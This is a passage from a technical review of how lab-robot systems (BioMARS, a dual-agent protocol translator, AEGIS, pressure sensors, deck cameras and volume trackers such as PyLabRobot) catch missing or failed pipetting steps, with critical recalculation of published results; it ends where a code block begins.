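The code generator alone omitted the middle line, but the version with the checker included it. Without that line, the pipette would pump air over a nearly dry pellet.

This is direct evidence that a checker can restore a missing step, but it is only one example, and a fairly easy one because the instruction stated both the liquid and the volume. A simple rule against resuspending cells in a tube that the program has just emptied would have found the same fault. The example doesn't show that the checker could supply a step the protocol never mentions.

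BioMARS also moved three types of living cells into fresh dishes. Two days later, the cells' metabolic activity did not differ significantly from that of cells a person had handled. Cells left without medium would probably have done much worse, so this result is good evidence that the robot carried out the essential steps. Qiu and colleagues note that people still occasionally had to oversee critical settings such as pipetting volumes and centrifuge parameters.

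### Checking each action by camera

The Inspector looks for failures while the robot is moving. Of the 20 error scenarios the group listed, nine involve a pipette tip that is missing or falls off, and four involve a missing dish, tube or bottle. The other seven concern lids, a centrifuge rotor in the wrong position, or a platform that has not been raised to bring the dish within reach of the pipette.

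An image-recognition model compares each camera frame with reference images of the correct action in about 0.3 seconds. If the frame looks wrong, a slower model that handles both images and language checks it. The robot stops only if this second model also detects an error.

Qiu and colleagues emphasize that the second model reduced the false-alarm rate from 8.7% to 1.4%. But it can only cancel alarms, so it can't find an error that the first model missed. The group gives the first model's recall, the share of real errors it detected, as 94.0%. For the two models together, it gives the precision P (the share of alarms that were real) as 95.7% and the F1 score as 80.7%. Recall R follows from

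F1 = 2PR / (P + R), so R = F1 × P / (2P − F1) ≈ 0.70

The combined system therefore missed about 30% of errors, compared with 6% for the first model alone. Accepting more missed errors to reduce false alarms may be sensible if the alarms keep interrupting long experiments, but it is a poor choice if a missed error would ruin irreplaceable cells.

Like the liquid check on the Opentrons Flex, the Inspector cannot catch a missing `add_liquid` call, because all 20 scenarios occur during an action that the code has commanded. It would detect a tip falling off during resuspension, but none of the scenarios covers resuspending cells in an empty tube.

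### Unknown amounts in BioMARS 2.0

*BioMARS 2.0* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor with thirteen functions and new equipment for counting cells and photographing plates. The description of the resuspension function now includes a warning that the call "does not itself add medium".

The new version expands brief instructions. For example, it turns "Medium is changed every other day" into three calls that remove the old medium, add fresh medium from a particular bottle and return the dish to the incubator. The source gives no volume, so the system leaves that value blank. This is safer than guessing because people must approve each protocol before laboratory use, and they can see a blank when they review it.

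Some blanks are still risky. If a call to remove liquid doesn't specify how much to take out or how much to leave, the robot removes everything by default. One of the group's protocols replaces only half the medium at a time. If its removal call omitted the amount, the robot would empty the dish.

The group scored the commands for 119 steps taken from published protocols, using two language models:

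| What the score measures (out of 100) | Qwen 3.6 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Correct operations, none missing or extra | 94.3 | 93.2 |
| Required order | 96.7 | 93.8 |
| Values given in the source | 83.3 | 71.6 |
| Correct containers and handling | 76.6 | 80.4 |
| Handling of unknown values | 97.9 | 95.7 |

Both models were better at choosing operations than at filling in the details. In the medium-change example, DeepSeek included all three operations but chose the wrong medium. A fixed command list can't prevent this error, because a command to add the wrong liquid is still valid. The scores also provide little evidence about steps the robot cannot perform, because the group selected the 119 steps from a set of 206 partly for their suitability to the platform.

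### From a written protocol to device commands

The Korean system keeps its language model further from the hardware. In *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), one model, the parser, rewrites a protocol in a fixed format and separates the steps a person will do, such as diluting reagents and loading the reservoirs, from those the robot will do. A rule engine, which is ordinary code, then expands each robot step into commands for the robot's arms, pipettes and plate reader.

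A second model, the validator, receives the original protocol, the parser's version and the full list of commands. It checks for missing steps, wrong values and an unworkable order. If it finds an error, it sends the parser a description of the error, its location and how to correct it. The parser can make up to three attempts. The usual validator is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the parsers come from OpenAI and Meta.

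The rules supply a great deal that a written protocol leaves out:

| Step in the parser's version | Device commands | Examples of what the rules add |
|---|---|---|
| Wash 4 times with 300 µL | 34 | fitting tips, removing the used wash liquid, ejecting tips |
| Dispense 100 µL of antibody | 14 | choosing between the four-channel and single pipette |
| Incubate at room temperature for 2 hours | 4 | moving the plate, setting 20 °C, waiting 7,200 seconds |
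| Read absorbance at 450 nm | 12 | taking off the plate's lid, opening the reader, moving the plate in and out |

The last row includes the kind of command that was missing or late in the PRISM workflows. Here an engineer wrote the rule once, and it opens the reader before the plate arrives in every protocol that reads a plate.

### Three mistakes in an ELISA

Choi and colleagues tested the system on ELISA, a method that measures a protein using antibodies. An antibody fixed to the bottom of the well captures the protein, and a second antibody attaches to the captured protein. An enzyme binds to the second antibody and turns a colourless liquid, the substrate, blue. Washing between steps removes anything that has not bound. An acid called the stop solution then halts the reaction and turns the liquid yellow, and a plate reader measures the colour.

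In the group's worked example, the parser's first attempt had the wrong incubation time, the wrong number of washes and no stop solution. Any of these errors could spoil the data without stopping the robot. If the incubation is too short, less protein binds. If there are too few washes, loose enzyme colours wells that should stay clear. Without the stop solution, which is an acid, the reaction continues during the reading and the liquid stays blue, but the plate reader is set to measure yellow.

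The validator reported all three faults, and the parser's second attempt passed. Comparing the robot's steps with the source is well suited to catching these errors, because the written protocol gives the time, the wash count and the stop solution. The missing stop solution is also a real omission, since the robot's steps left out a whole reagent.

Another of the group's illustrations may itself be missing a step. It shows an ELISA protocol next to the parser's output, which assigns the enzyme to reservoir 3 but has no step that dispenses from it. Perhaps the group shortened the output to fit the figure. If run as printed, the output would make the robot add substrate to wells with no enzyme, and the whole plate would stay colourless. A rule that the robot must use every loaded reservoir at least once would detect this without a second model.

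### Seven parsers and three validators

The main experiment used 30 ELISA protocols from commercial kits. Each of seven parsers worked with each of three validators, and the group compared the output with an answer key prepared by experts. The score is

accuracy = [max(C₁ − P₁, 0) + max(C₂ − P₂, 0)] / (T₁ + T₂)

where C is the number of correct items, P is the penalty for extra ones and T is the number in the answer key. The subscript 1 refers to the values in the parser's version, and 2 to the device commands and their values.

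The score counts individual commands, so a missing step lowers the score more if it needs more commands. One of the group's examples has five steps and 78 commands. Leaving out the wash would lose 34 commands (44%), while leaving out the two-hour incubation would lose only four (5%), though either omission could ruin the test.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the validator, the published scores were:

| Parser | Before correction | After the third attempt |
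|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.998 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.931 | about 0.95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | about 0.4 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0.4 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 | 0.35 to 0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.069 | about 0.13 |

The seventh parser, o4-mini, also improved. Later attempts added little to the gain from the first attempt shown after the uncorrected baseline. With GPT-5 or Llama 4 Maverick as the validator, scores hardly changed for any parser, and a few fell slightly.

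Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick approving translations too readily, but their own pass rates don't fit that explanation well. As the validator, GPT-5 approved only 5% to 60% of the smaller parsers' translations at the first attempt, and almost none of the rest passed later. GPT-5 therefore rejected many translations, but its feedback didn't lead to better ones. The quality of the feedback seems to have mattered more than the strictness of the validator.

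The approvals from Sonnet 4.6, the validator, were not fully reliable either. It eventually passed about 40% of GPT-4.1-nano's translations, although that parser's average accuracy was only about 0.13. If that average covers all 30 protocols, the approved translations averaged at most about 0.33 (0.13/0.4), even if every rejected one scored zero.

### How much each part contributed

The fixed list, the separate checker and the repeated attempts could each reduce errors. In BioMARS's 300-step test, the four-point gain came from adding the checker. The test doesn't measure the fixed list's effect, because the code generator appears to have used the same eleven functions with and without the checker.

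Choi and colleagues tested the rule engine by having GPT-5 write the device commands directly instead. This was slower and less accurate, mostly because of errors in tip use, plate coordinates and the order of steps. But the comparison favours the rule engine, because the researchers made the answer key by running the experts' version of each protocol through that same engine. A correct parse therefore gets full marks automatically, while GPT-5 could lose marks for a different sequence of commands that would also work. The rules probably help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

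The strongest parser, GPT-5 with the rule engine, scored 0.998 before any correction, which left almost nothing for the validator to fix. Sonnet 4.6's feedback roughly doubled the scores of four of the weaker parsers. Models have improved since these tests, so a parser chosen today may well perform more like GPT-5, at least for standard ELISA kits.

Parsers paired with GPT-5 or Llama 4 Maverick could also make three attempts, but without useful feedback they gained almost nothing from the retries. The group kept the random seed and temperature the same for each attempt, which makes a model likely to repeat its output, so the experiment doesn't show what several independent attempts would have achieved.

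It is also unclear whether Sonnet 4.6 helped because it came from a different family or because it was a good checker. A different family was not enough, since GPT-5 didn't help the Llama parsers and Llama 4 Maverick didn't help the GPT parsers. This is compatible with Lu and colleagues' finding that checking across families works best on average, because they averaged each checker's results over many solvers, which can hide pairs that gain nothing. A useful next experiment, which Choi and colleagues didn't try, would be to have Sonnet 4.6 parse the protocols and check its own work.

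The group also ran two protocols on the real robot: a simple dispensing task and a Bradford assay, which measures protein by the colour of a dye. GPT-5 was the parser and Sonnet 4.6 was the validator, and both protocols passed at the first attempt. In the assay, the colour deepened steadily across five standards of known concentration, which is good evidence that those wells received both protein and dye.

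The published results for the unknown samples are harder to trust. Choi and colleagues report 2.2 to 4.5 µg/mL, but a straight line fitted to their standards gives about 13.4 to 15.7 µg/mL for the same readings. The difference is 11.2 µg/mL for every sample, which would happen if the calculation subtracted a background reading from the samples but not from the standards. The validator had approved the commands, but checking commands would not reveal a mistake in the later arithmetic.

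### Steps that the source leaves out

Like ProtoPilot's second gate, Choi and colleagues' validator compares the code with a written procedure. If the ELISA manual leaves out the stop solution, the validator will probably pass a translation that leaves it out too. It might detect the gap using general knowledge of ELISA, but its task is to compare the two documents. The group's test doesn't measure whether it can detect such gaps, because the answer key comes from the same manuals.

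To discourage the parser from filling such gaps, the Korean system's prompt restricts it to information in the source. This reduces the risk of invented steps but leaves real omissions in place. The rule engine still adds unstated device actions, such as changing tips, because they depend on the robot and not on the biology, but it has no rule that every ELISA needs a stop solution.

BioMARS gives its models more freedom. In the 2025 version, the Biologist has a knowledge checker that reviews the biological content and another component that reviews the logic of the workflow. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a protocol for changing the medium on liver-derived cells. With only the workflow review, the protocol didn't specify what the medium contained. With both reviews, it specified the medium and the incubator conditions. These additions come from retrieved documents and the model's knowledge, so they could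 be wrong.

BioMARS 2.0 relies more on a single published method. It builds a plan that should include necessary preparations, then ordinary code checks that every planned step appears in the final text. The check can't detect steps missing from the plan itself. Experts scored these protocols 15% to 21% higher than those from FlashRAG, a general tool for writing from retrieved documents. In one comparison, FlashRAG's protocol for growing retinal tissue left out the oxygen levels and the schedule for changing the medium.

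Filling gaps in a protocol is safer when users can see what was added. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of robots in research, argues that software translating a protocol should also output the values it chose, the alternatives it rejected, the preconditions and any errors. For BioMARS, such a record could mark `add_liquid` as an addition, so a biologist could confirm the medium and volume before the robot used them.

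## AEGIS: written assay rules before the run and a camera during it

AEGIS, a checker for the OT-2 that Setty and colleagues at Argonne and the University of Chicago described in July 2026, has two parts. One checks the code before the run against rules for the type of experiment. A validator that instead compares the code with a written procedure will usually miss any step that both leave out. The other part of AEGIS monitors the pipette through a webcam and can pause the robot.

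### Twenty-two rules and a guide to the commands

The group wrote 22 rules covering five kinds of assay, or laboratory test. Each rule has an identifier, a sentence in English, a severity level and a list of the assays it applies to. Some also include hints about what to look for in the code. In plain words, two of the PCR rules are:

- Use a fresh tip between any DNA sample and a no-template control. (The group calls this rule PCR-2.)
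- Put master mix in the reactions.

Other rules require the robot to mix after each step of a dilution series or to give a drug only to the wells meant to receive it. A laboratory can add an assay by editing the rules file, without changing the software.

AEGIS checks a protocol by sending a language model the rules, the Python source code and a short guide to the Opentrons commands in one request. The model identifies the assay, goes through the rules one at a time, lists the wells that break each rule, and passes or fails the protocol. The guide matters because `transfer` uses a single tip by default, so a script can break PCR-2 without containing a line about tips.

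Like Fox and colleagues' most successful checker, AEGIS works through a list, but people write AEGIS's list, so the model can't drop an item from it.

The model in AEGIS has to infer what a script is for from its structure, variable names and comments, because it isn't given a description of the experiment. All five models in the group's test did this correctly for every protocol, but the scripts had helpful names and comments. If a script called its tubes `t[0]` and `t[1]` and had no comments, nothing would distinguish master mix from water.

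The master-mix rule covers cases A and C of the eight-well example. Case B needs a rule requiring DNA in every sample well. Setty and colleagues don't describe one, although a model might notice the omission anyway. No general rule could catch code that handles five samples when the scientist wanted six. Catching that error requires comparing the code with the request, which Choi and colleagues' validator and ProtoPilot's second gate are meant to do.

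### Twenty-four protocols and five models

The group tested the code check on 24 OT-2 protocols. Eleven came from Opentrons' tutorials and protocol library and were supposedly correct. The other 13 each contained one planted error, such as a missing master-mix step, a dilution series run in the wrong direction, or a tip shared between DNA and a no-template control.

Two of the tutorial scripts turned out to reuse tips in a way that breaks a rule. The group therefore used two scoring methods. Strict scoring keeps the original labels, so a model loses marks for flagging those two scripts. Adjusted scoring counts them as faulty, which makes 15 faulty protocols and nine sound ones. The best result was 15 faults found with one false alarm, so the adjusted score is

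F1 = (2 × 15) / (2 × 15 + 1 + 0) = 30/31 = 0.97

With the original labels, the same answers would score 26/29, or 0.90.

The group ran each model with the rules and again without them, keeping the guide to the commands both times.

| Model | False alarms on 9 sound protocols, with rules | Adjusted F1, with rules | False alarms, without rules | Adjusted F1, without rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1 | 0.97 | 6 | 0.80 |
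| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 1 | 0.97 | 8 | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 | 0.97 | 3 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 0.94 | 8 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 0.91 | 8 | 0.79 |

All five models caught the 13 planted errors in both conditions, so false alarms account for almost all of the differences. A program that searched the code for fixed patterns, with no language model, scored 0.74. It missed five of the 15 errors, mostly those that could be found only by following the code through a loop or from one function to another.

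F1 is a generous measure here because most of the protocols are faulty. A checker that rejected everything would find all 15 errors, raise nine false alarms and score 30/39, or 0.77. That beats the pattern search and nearly equals GPT-4o without rules, which rejected all but one of the 24 protocols. A model that rejects nearly every protocol will probably reject one with a missing master-mix step, whether or not it has analyzed the chemistry correctly. The results with the rules are much better evidence of a useful check, because the models accepted most of the sound protocols and still rejected every faulty one.

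Nemotron-3 Ultra, whose weights NVIDIA publishes for anyone to use, did as well as the best commercial models. It took about 57 seconds per protocol on a free service, compared with about 6 seconds for GPT-4o. Both are fast enough for a check that runs once before an experiment lasting hours. More capable models are now available, but a newer model won't necessarily raise fewer false alarms, since Sonnet 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4.

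### False alarms and missed errors

Setty and colleagues describe the remaining false alarms as harmless and say that the code check "never misses a real bug". Both claims are stronger than the data justify.

Finding 13 errors out of 13 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate of up to about 21%, because a checker that misses 21% of errors would still find 13 in a row about one time in twenty (0.79¹³ ≈ 0.05). The group also gave Opus 4 three protocols containing a total of eight planted errors, and it found all eight. This adds some evidence, but less than eight independent tests would, because errors in the same script aren't independent.

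Without rules, o4-mini raised six false alarms, and its published score of 0.80 suggests that it also missed one error. It would have scored 30/36, or 0.83, if it had found all 15 errors. Finding 14 gives 28/35, or 0.80, so o4-mini probably approved one of the two flawed tutorials.

A larger limitation is that each planted error broke a rule already in the database. The group acknowledges that the test measures rule coverage, not the ability to find unfamiliar errors. Models caught the same 13 errors without the rules, which offers some hope that they can go beyond the list. But the errors were textbook mistakes, and most of the models were rejecting nearly everything. A better test would plant errors that no rule mentions, leave the rules in place, and count how many the models catch. Models might catch fewer of these errors with the rules than without them if they treat the list as complete.

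The share of warnings that are false alarms depends on how often the code is wrong. Suppose five in every 100 generated scripts contain an error. A checker that catches all five but also flags one in nine correct scripts would raise about 11 false alarms, so roughly one warning in three would be genuine. At Sonnet 4.5's rate of three in nine, about one in seven would be. People tend to stop reading warnings that are usually wrong. If software sends each warning back to the model that wrote the code, as in the repair loops described earlier, a false alarm could also lead the model to change a correct script. Setty and colleagues tested the checker by itself, so they didn't measure how often this would happen.

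Opus 4 raised one false alarm. It flagged a script for possible tip reuse because the script used explicit commands to pick up and drop a tip for each transfer, which is safe but unusual.

### Four images of a pipette tip

The second part of AEGIS looks for failures that don't come from the code, such as a missing tip or a tip that doesn't empty. A webcam in front of the robot takes one picture per second against a sheet of black cardboard. The robot's software reports when each pipetting command finishes, and AEGIS uses those times to pick four images for each well: one each of the liquid being drawn up, moved and released, and one taken just afterwards.

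An image-recognition model finds the tip in each picture. AEGIS crops the four pictures to 48 × 48 grey pixels and joins them into a list of 4 × 48 × 48 = 9,216 numbers. It then compares this list with examples of normal pipetting using principal component analysis, a method that finds the main ways in which examples vary. From 26 normal wells, the group extracted 15 patterns that account for 97.7% of the variation. For a new well, AEGIS combines these patterns into the closest match it can make. The score is the squared difference between the real images and that match:

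score = ‖x − x̂‖²

where x is the real list of numbers and x̂ is the match. A normal well should have a low score, and a tip still full of dye after dispensing should have a high one. The method never needs examples of failures, which are tedious to collect.

Changes in lighting and camera position can double the image scores from one day to the next. AEGIS therefore treats the first six wells of each run as normal and uses their scores to set an accepted range. If a later well's score falls outside that range, or if the software can't find a tip, AEGIS sends the images to Claude Opus 4.7, a model that handles both pictures and text. The prompt requires three assessments, from a sceptical, a routine and an expert point of view. AEGIS pauses the robot if any of them is "fail", but never because of the image score alone.

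The group first tested the image score on recorded wells, without the language model. They used a 1,000 µL pipette and set the threshold for each plate from that plate's first normal well.

| Planted failure | Detected |
|---|---|
| A quarter of the liquid dispensed | 3 of 3 |
| Half dispensed | 2 of 3 |
| Three quarters dispensed | 1 of 3 |
| Other partial dispenses, single or accumulating | 11 of 15 |
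| Nothing dispensed | 5 of 6 |
| Air bubble | 1 of 6 |
| **Total** | **23 of 36** |

The method detects large failures better than small ones. It flagged 64% of the failures but also six of the ten normal wells used to test it, so it barely distinguishes between them. The published F1 score of 0.71 does not reflect this weakness, because flagging every well would have scored 72/82, or 0.88.

A randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen normal well about 80% of the time, so the scores are informative. But the threshold is hard to choose because a single normal well is a poor guide to the rest of the plate. Ten normal wells are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely, but these results still support the decision not to let the image score stop the robot.

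The method did worse with a 20 µL pipette, the kind used in the eight-well example, detecting only 31% of failures. The tip covers too few pixels in the webcam image, and more training examples didn't help.

### Dye, water and the delay before stopping

Setty and colleagues then planted failures in live runs on an OT-2, with five runs per condition. They compared the default setting, in which the image score determines which wells go to the language model, with a setting that sends every well after the first six to the model.

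| Failure and liquid | Default | Every well sent to the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dispense, red dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partial dispense, yellow dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partial dispense, water | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Nothing drawn up, red dye | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| No tip, red dye | 5 of 5 | not run |

The language model does well when an error leaves something visible, such as a column of red dye in the tip. It is less reliable when the tip never filled, because a tip is also empty after a normal dispense. The two cases differ only in the earlier image, taken while the tip should be carrying liquid, but the model often based its answer on the last image.

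Water is almost invisible in a clear plastic tip. The model's one success with water was a low-confidence answer that gave the wrong type of failure, and in another water run it paused the robot over a normal well. The paper's conclusions list water among the liquids on which AEGIS caught planted failures, but that single answer is weak evidence for the claim. Poor detection of water is a serious limitation for molecular biology, where DNA samples and many reagents are colourless. Setty and colleagues suggest photographing the plate from above after the run. An early version of a post-run review found the partial dispense of water that the live system had missed.

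Across nine runs, the robot stopped an average of 13.27 seconds after a failed dispense. AEGIS needs about 4 seconds to collect the images and 5.5 seconds for the language model's answer, and the OT-2 then finishes its current operation before it pauses. In the test protocols, the robot dropped the tip after every well, so it paused before reaching the next well. If a protocol uses the same tip for several wells, the robot could contaminate or underfill the next well before stopping.

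The language model costs about 11 cents per well, or $10.33 for a 96-well plate if it examines every well. The group estimates $1.63 per plate for the default setting, assuming that only 15.7% of wells need the model. That share looks low because AEGIS accepts scores only within 0.7 median absolute deviations of the median of the first six wells. By definition, about half of the scores in a set lie within one median absolute deviation, so a narrower band would normally exclude at least half of the six wells that define it. If later wells varied as much as those six, the model would have to examine at least half of them, at around $5 per plate, which is still cheap compared with a ruined plate of patient samples.

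### Why the camera can't find a missing transfer

AEGIS collects images only when the robot reports a pipetting command. If the code never commands a transfer, AEGIS has no images of it to score. In case A, the camera would record eight normal transfers of DNA or water and no sign that the master mix was missing. In case C, it would record no pipetting at all. Pressure sensors and the camera inspector in BioMARS have the same limitation.

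Using the first six wells as the baseline creates another gap. If the master-mix tube is empty from the start, all six will show an empty tip, and AEGIS will treat that as normal. The method can tolerate one abnormal well among the six but not a group of them. An eight-well run would also leave only two wells to monitor.

A photograph of the finished plate is more promising for catching omissions, because it shows the wells whether or not the code mentioned them. The robot's arm blocks the view from above during pipetting, so the picture has to be taken once the arm is out of the way. According to Opentrons' *Versioning*, protocols have been able to take pictures with the OT-2's or the Flex's built-in camera since version 2.27 of the programming interface. A picture taken before the thermocycler closes could reveal the empty wells in case C while there was still time to fill them. It would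 be harder to tell 5 µL from 20 µL of clear liquid, as in case A.

### Pressure in the pipette

More expensive robots detect failed pipetting by measuring air pressure, which avoids the problem with clear liquids. Hamilton's *pressure data affecting automated pipetting accuracy* describes a sensor in the air space between the piston and the liquid. As the piston rises, the pressure drops and liquid enters the tip. When the piston stops, the pressure settles slightly below that of the surrounding air, and this difference holds the liquid up:

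P = P₀ − ρgh

where P₀ is atmospheric pressure, ρ the density of the liquid, g the acceleration due to gravity and h the height of the liquid in the tip. A 15 mm column of water lowers the pressure by about 150 pascals, or 0.15% of atmospheric pressure. The effect is small, but it doesn't depend on colour.

Each kind of failure changes the pressure trace differently. A clot blocks the tip and makes the pressure fall much further than usual. If the tube runs out of liquid, the trace begins normally and then settles at too high a pressure. Foam makes the trace jump about. But a sensor doesn't always stop the run. UniteLabs, which makes software for laboratory robots, describes two modes for Hamilton's system. One only records the pressure. The other compares it with limits the user has set for that liquid and volume, and stops the piston if the pressure goes outside them.

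*Use of Total Aspiration and Dispense Monitoring* (Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News, 2010), which a Hamilton employee co-wrote, describes a run of 35 samples at a company that analyses drugs in blood plasma. Two pressure traces lacked the usual initial drop, which suggested air bubbles, and chemical analysis confirmed that those two transfers had gone wrong. In normal use, the company has the robot return the liquid and try again. If the second attempt also fails, the robot moves on and lists the well for the operator.

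The same article puts the usual failure rate at about one in every 1,000 or more pipetting steps. At that rate, with one transfer per well, about one 96-well plate in ten would contain a failure. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of transfers would raise about one false alarm per plate, or ten for every real failure. The OT-2 may fail more often than a Hamilton robot, but the figure gives a rough idea of how low a camera monitor's false-alarm rate has to be. AEGIS has had too few live runs to show whether its rate is near that level.

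Cameras and pressure sensors can also work together. In *A Study on Micropipetting Detection Technology of Automatic Enzyme Immunoassay Analyzer*, Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2018) used pressure to detect a faulty transfer, then photographed the tip to measure how much liquid it held. In tests with animal serum, calibration reduced the camera's error from 8–10% to less than 2%, and the instrument could then correct the volume. A colourless liquid would probably be harder to measure this way.

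Some robots check the liquid supply before pipetting. Tecan's software gives one warning when it detects no liquid in a well and another when a well holds less than the requested volume. The Opentrons Flex can pause at an empty well, and it also pauses if the pressure suggests a clogged or bent tip, according to Opentrons' *Protocol Run*. The operator can refill an empty well and retry, or skip the step. If the operator skips it, the run will be missing a step, but the run summary will still record the error.

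The Flex's sensors don't check every channel or every tip pickup. Opentrons' *Pipettes* states that the 8-channel and 96-channel models have pressure sensors on only two channels each. On the 96-channel model, the other 94 channels can't detect liquid, so an empty well in the middle of a plate could go unnoticed. The sensor that confirms the tips are attached is also switched off when the pipette picks up only one, two or three tips in its partial-pickup mode.

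### Checking the deck before the run

Even a complete script fails if a person puts the wrong plate on the robot. *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers* (Qiu, Kamrany and colleagues, 2026) describes a UCLA system that checks the deck of an Opentrons Flex using a webcam costing about $60. The software divides the image into 14 regions, assigns the contents of each to one of 17 classes (including "empty"), and compares the result with a library of expected layouts. It marks each item as correct, missing, in the wrong slot or not part of the protocol. A check takes about 2 seconds on a laptop, or 4 seconds through a cloud server.

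The UCLA group watched a technician prepare a deck for a respiratory-virus test. The software correctly reported one slot as empty, then as holding a base, and finally as holding a plate on that base. In 29 images of the completed deck, the software gave the right status for 95.8% of slots.

That percentage is less reassuring for a whole deck. In 15 of the 29 images, the software mistook one metal tube holder for a similar one, so at least half of the checks included a false warning. The errors clustered again when the group varied the camera position and lighting. From one position under bright light, the software misidentified the same metal block in all 25 images. Taking more pictures from the same place won't fix this kind of error, but moving the camera or changing the light might.

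These tests mostly used correct decks, so they measure false alarms better than missed errors. The group shows the software flagging a misplaced tip rack, but hasn't collected enough real mistakes to estimate how many it would catch. The software chooses the expected layout by picking the best match from its library, so if someone prepared a perfect deck for the wrong experiment, it could match the deck to that experiment and mark everything as correct. The screen displays the chosen protocol, but the operator has to notice that it's the wrong one. The software also can't prevent a run from starting.

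Commercial systems also use cameras to check the deck. Revvity sells an overhead camera that compares the deck with the selected protocol before and during a run. Tecan's DeckCheck compares a photograph with a reference image in less than 1.5 seconds and with 95% reliability, according to *Digital support for lab techs helps them avoid mistakes* (2022), an article from CSEM, the research centre that developed DeckCheck. But the UCLA group notes that Tecan's manual lists differences DeckCheck can't flag, including the wrong type of tip and a plate turned by 180 degrees. If a plate is turned this way, liquid meant for the first well goes into the last, and every result is assigned to the wrong sample.

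Deck checking could occasionally expose a missing step in the code. Suppose a scientist puts out a reservoir of master mix, but the generated script neither loads nor uses it. If the expected layout came from the script, the software would flag the reservoir as unneeded, and the scientist might realise that the script is incomplete. People currently enter the layouts by hand, although the UCLA group plans to generate them from protocol files. Even then, the check would expose the missing step only if the reagent had its own container on the deck. In the eight-well example, the master mix shares a rack with the samples, and the software identifies the rack but not the tubes in it.

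## Software that tracks what each well contains: PyLabRobot, UniLabOS, LabCompiler and EOS

Software can calculate what each well should contain before the robot moves. It starts with a record of the wells' contents, updates it for each transfer in the code, and compares the result with what the next step needs. This can expose a transfer missing from the code, because a well that no command fills stays at zero in the record. A camera watching the pipette can't detect that omission. Several hardware abstractions keep such a record, but whether they catch a missing transfer depends on when they check the record and what they compare it with.

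### What an abstraction needs in order to catch an omission

PyLabRobot (Wierenga, Golas and colleagues, 2023) is an open-source Python library for controlling laboratory robots. It reduces pipetting to four basic commands: pick up tips, drop tips, aspirate and dispense. A separate module for each make of robot translates these commands into that machine's instructions, so a scientist can write a protocol once and adapt it to a Hamilton, a Tecan or an OT-2. The shared commands make code portable but do nothing about missing steps, so a protocol that omits the master mix will omit it on every robot.

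An abstraction can catch a missing step only if its commands have preconditions. If "the lid is open" had been a precondition of moving a plate into the thermocycler, MADSci would have rejected the faulty PRISM workflows before any simulation. After a command is rejected, a person or a model still has to add the missing step.

The software also needs a way to check whether the precondition holds. A thermocycler can report the position of its lid, but most robots can't measure what is in a well. Checks on liquids therefore depend on state tracking, in which the software works out a well's contents from earlier transfers.

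For device actions there is a simpler solution, which is to combine them into one command:

```python
def load_thermocycler(plate):
    if thermocycler.is_running() or thermocycler.holds_plate():
        raise RuntimeError("thermocycler is in use")
    thermocycler.open_lid()
    arm.move(plate, thermocycler)
    thermocycler.close_lid()
```

A model that calls `load_thermocycler` can't omit the step that opens the lid or put it too late in the sequence. The combined command still needs its own preconditions, because without the first two lines it could open the lid while someone else's plate is in the middle of a run.

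Combined commands work well for actions that are the same every time, such as opening the lid before a plate goes in. But an engineer can't know which samples a scientist will test next week, so missing liquids need a different kind of check.

### Volume checks in BioCoder and PyLabRobot

The idea of checking a protocol by adding up volumes predates language models. In *Biocoder*, Ananthanarayanan and Thies (2010) presented a C++ library for writing biology protocols as programs and translating them into English for a person to follow. They wrote 66 protocols in it, averaging 52 instructions each.

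They also wrote a checker that simulates a protocol and tracks the volume in every container. It reports an error if a step would overfill a container or remove more liquid than the container holds. Some steps, such as centrifugation, can leave an unknown volume, so the checker tracks the smallest and largest possible volumes.

Ananthanarayanan and Thies ran the checker on all of their own protocols and on programs by two biology students. It found the same mistake in every version of a protocol for extracting DNA from bacteria, including their own. After an optional step moved the liquid into a new tube, each program left out the line that switched to that tube, so the later steps operated on the old, empty one. A colleague reviewing the code might easily have missed this too. The volume check found it because it didn't rely on anyone's assumptions about where the liquid was.

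It could detect the missing liquid only because a later step tried to use it. In the eight-well qPCR example, no step draws from the wells after the robot fills them, so a check for overfilling or removing more liquid than a well holds would accept an empty plate.

Steps that move no liquid can also go missing unnoticed. One of the students entered a centrifugation step as a comment instead of an instruction. A person reading the English version might still spin the tube, but an automated system would skip the step, and checking the volumes would not reveal the omission.

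The longest protocol, with 225 instructions for extracting and copying plant DNA, was also tested in a laboratory. An undergraduate who had never worked with plants followed the English version for about a week and got results comparable to those of earlier interns who had used the original. This is good evidence that the translation kept the essential steps, although a mentor was available to answer questions. No robot had run a BioCoder protocol, so the test isn't evidence about robots.

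PyLabRobot brought volume tracking to real machines. A tracker records how much liquid each container holds and how much space is left. Before sending a command to the robot, the software checks it against the current record and any commands already in the queue. If the robot completes the whole queue, the software updates the record, and if something fails, it discards the queued changes.

Wierenga and colleagues don't specify which volume errors block a command. The two figures in the tracker are enough to detect when a command would draw more liquid than a well contains or add more than it can hold. As in BioCoder, these checks would not flag a well that is never filled or drawn from. The tracker also needs someone to enter accurate starting volumes.

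The same paper includes a model's mistake that a volume tracker could catch. The group gave GPT-3.5 some sample PyLabRobot code and published its answers to four short requests. One request was to move 200 µL from column 1 of a plate to column 3. The library numbers the wells from 0, with eight to a column, so column 1 is wells 0 to 7. GPT-3.5's code drew from wells 8 to 15, which is column 2. If column 2 was empty, a tracker with the right starting volumes should reject the command, but if it held enough of another liquid, the command would pass the volume check and the robot would transfer the wrong liquid.

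Wierenga and colleagues state that the library's structure makes model-written code more reliable. Four examples with no comparison can't establish that, especially since one is wrong.

### Testing the eight wells before heating

To catch an empty plate, the software has to test the wells just before heating, as the 20 µL check sketched for the Opentrons simulator does. That check would accept water in place of DNA, so this version also compares the liquids:

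```python
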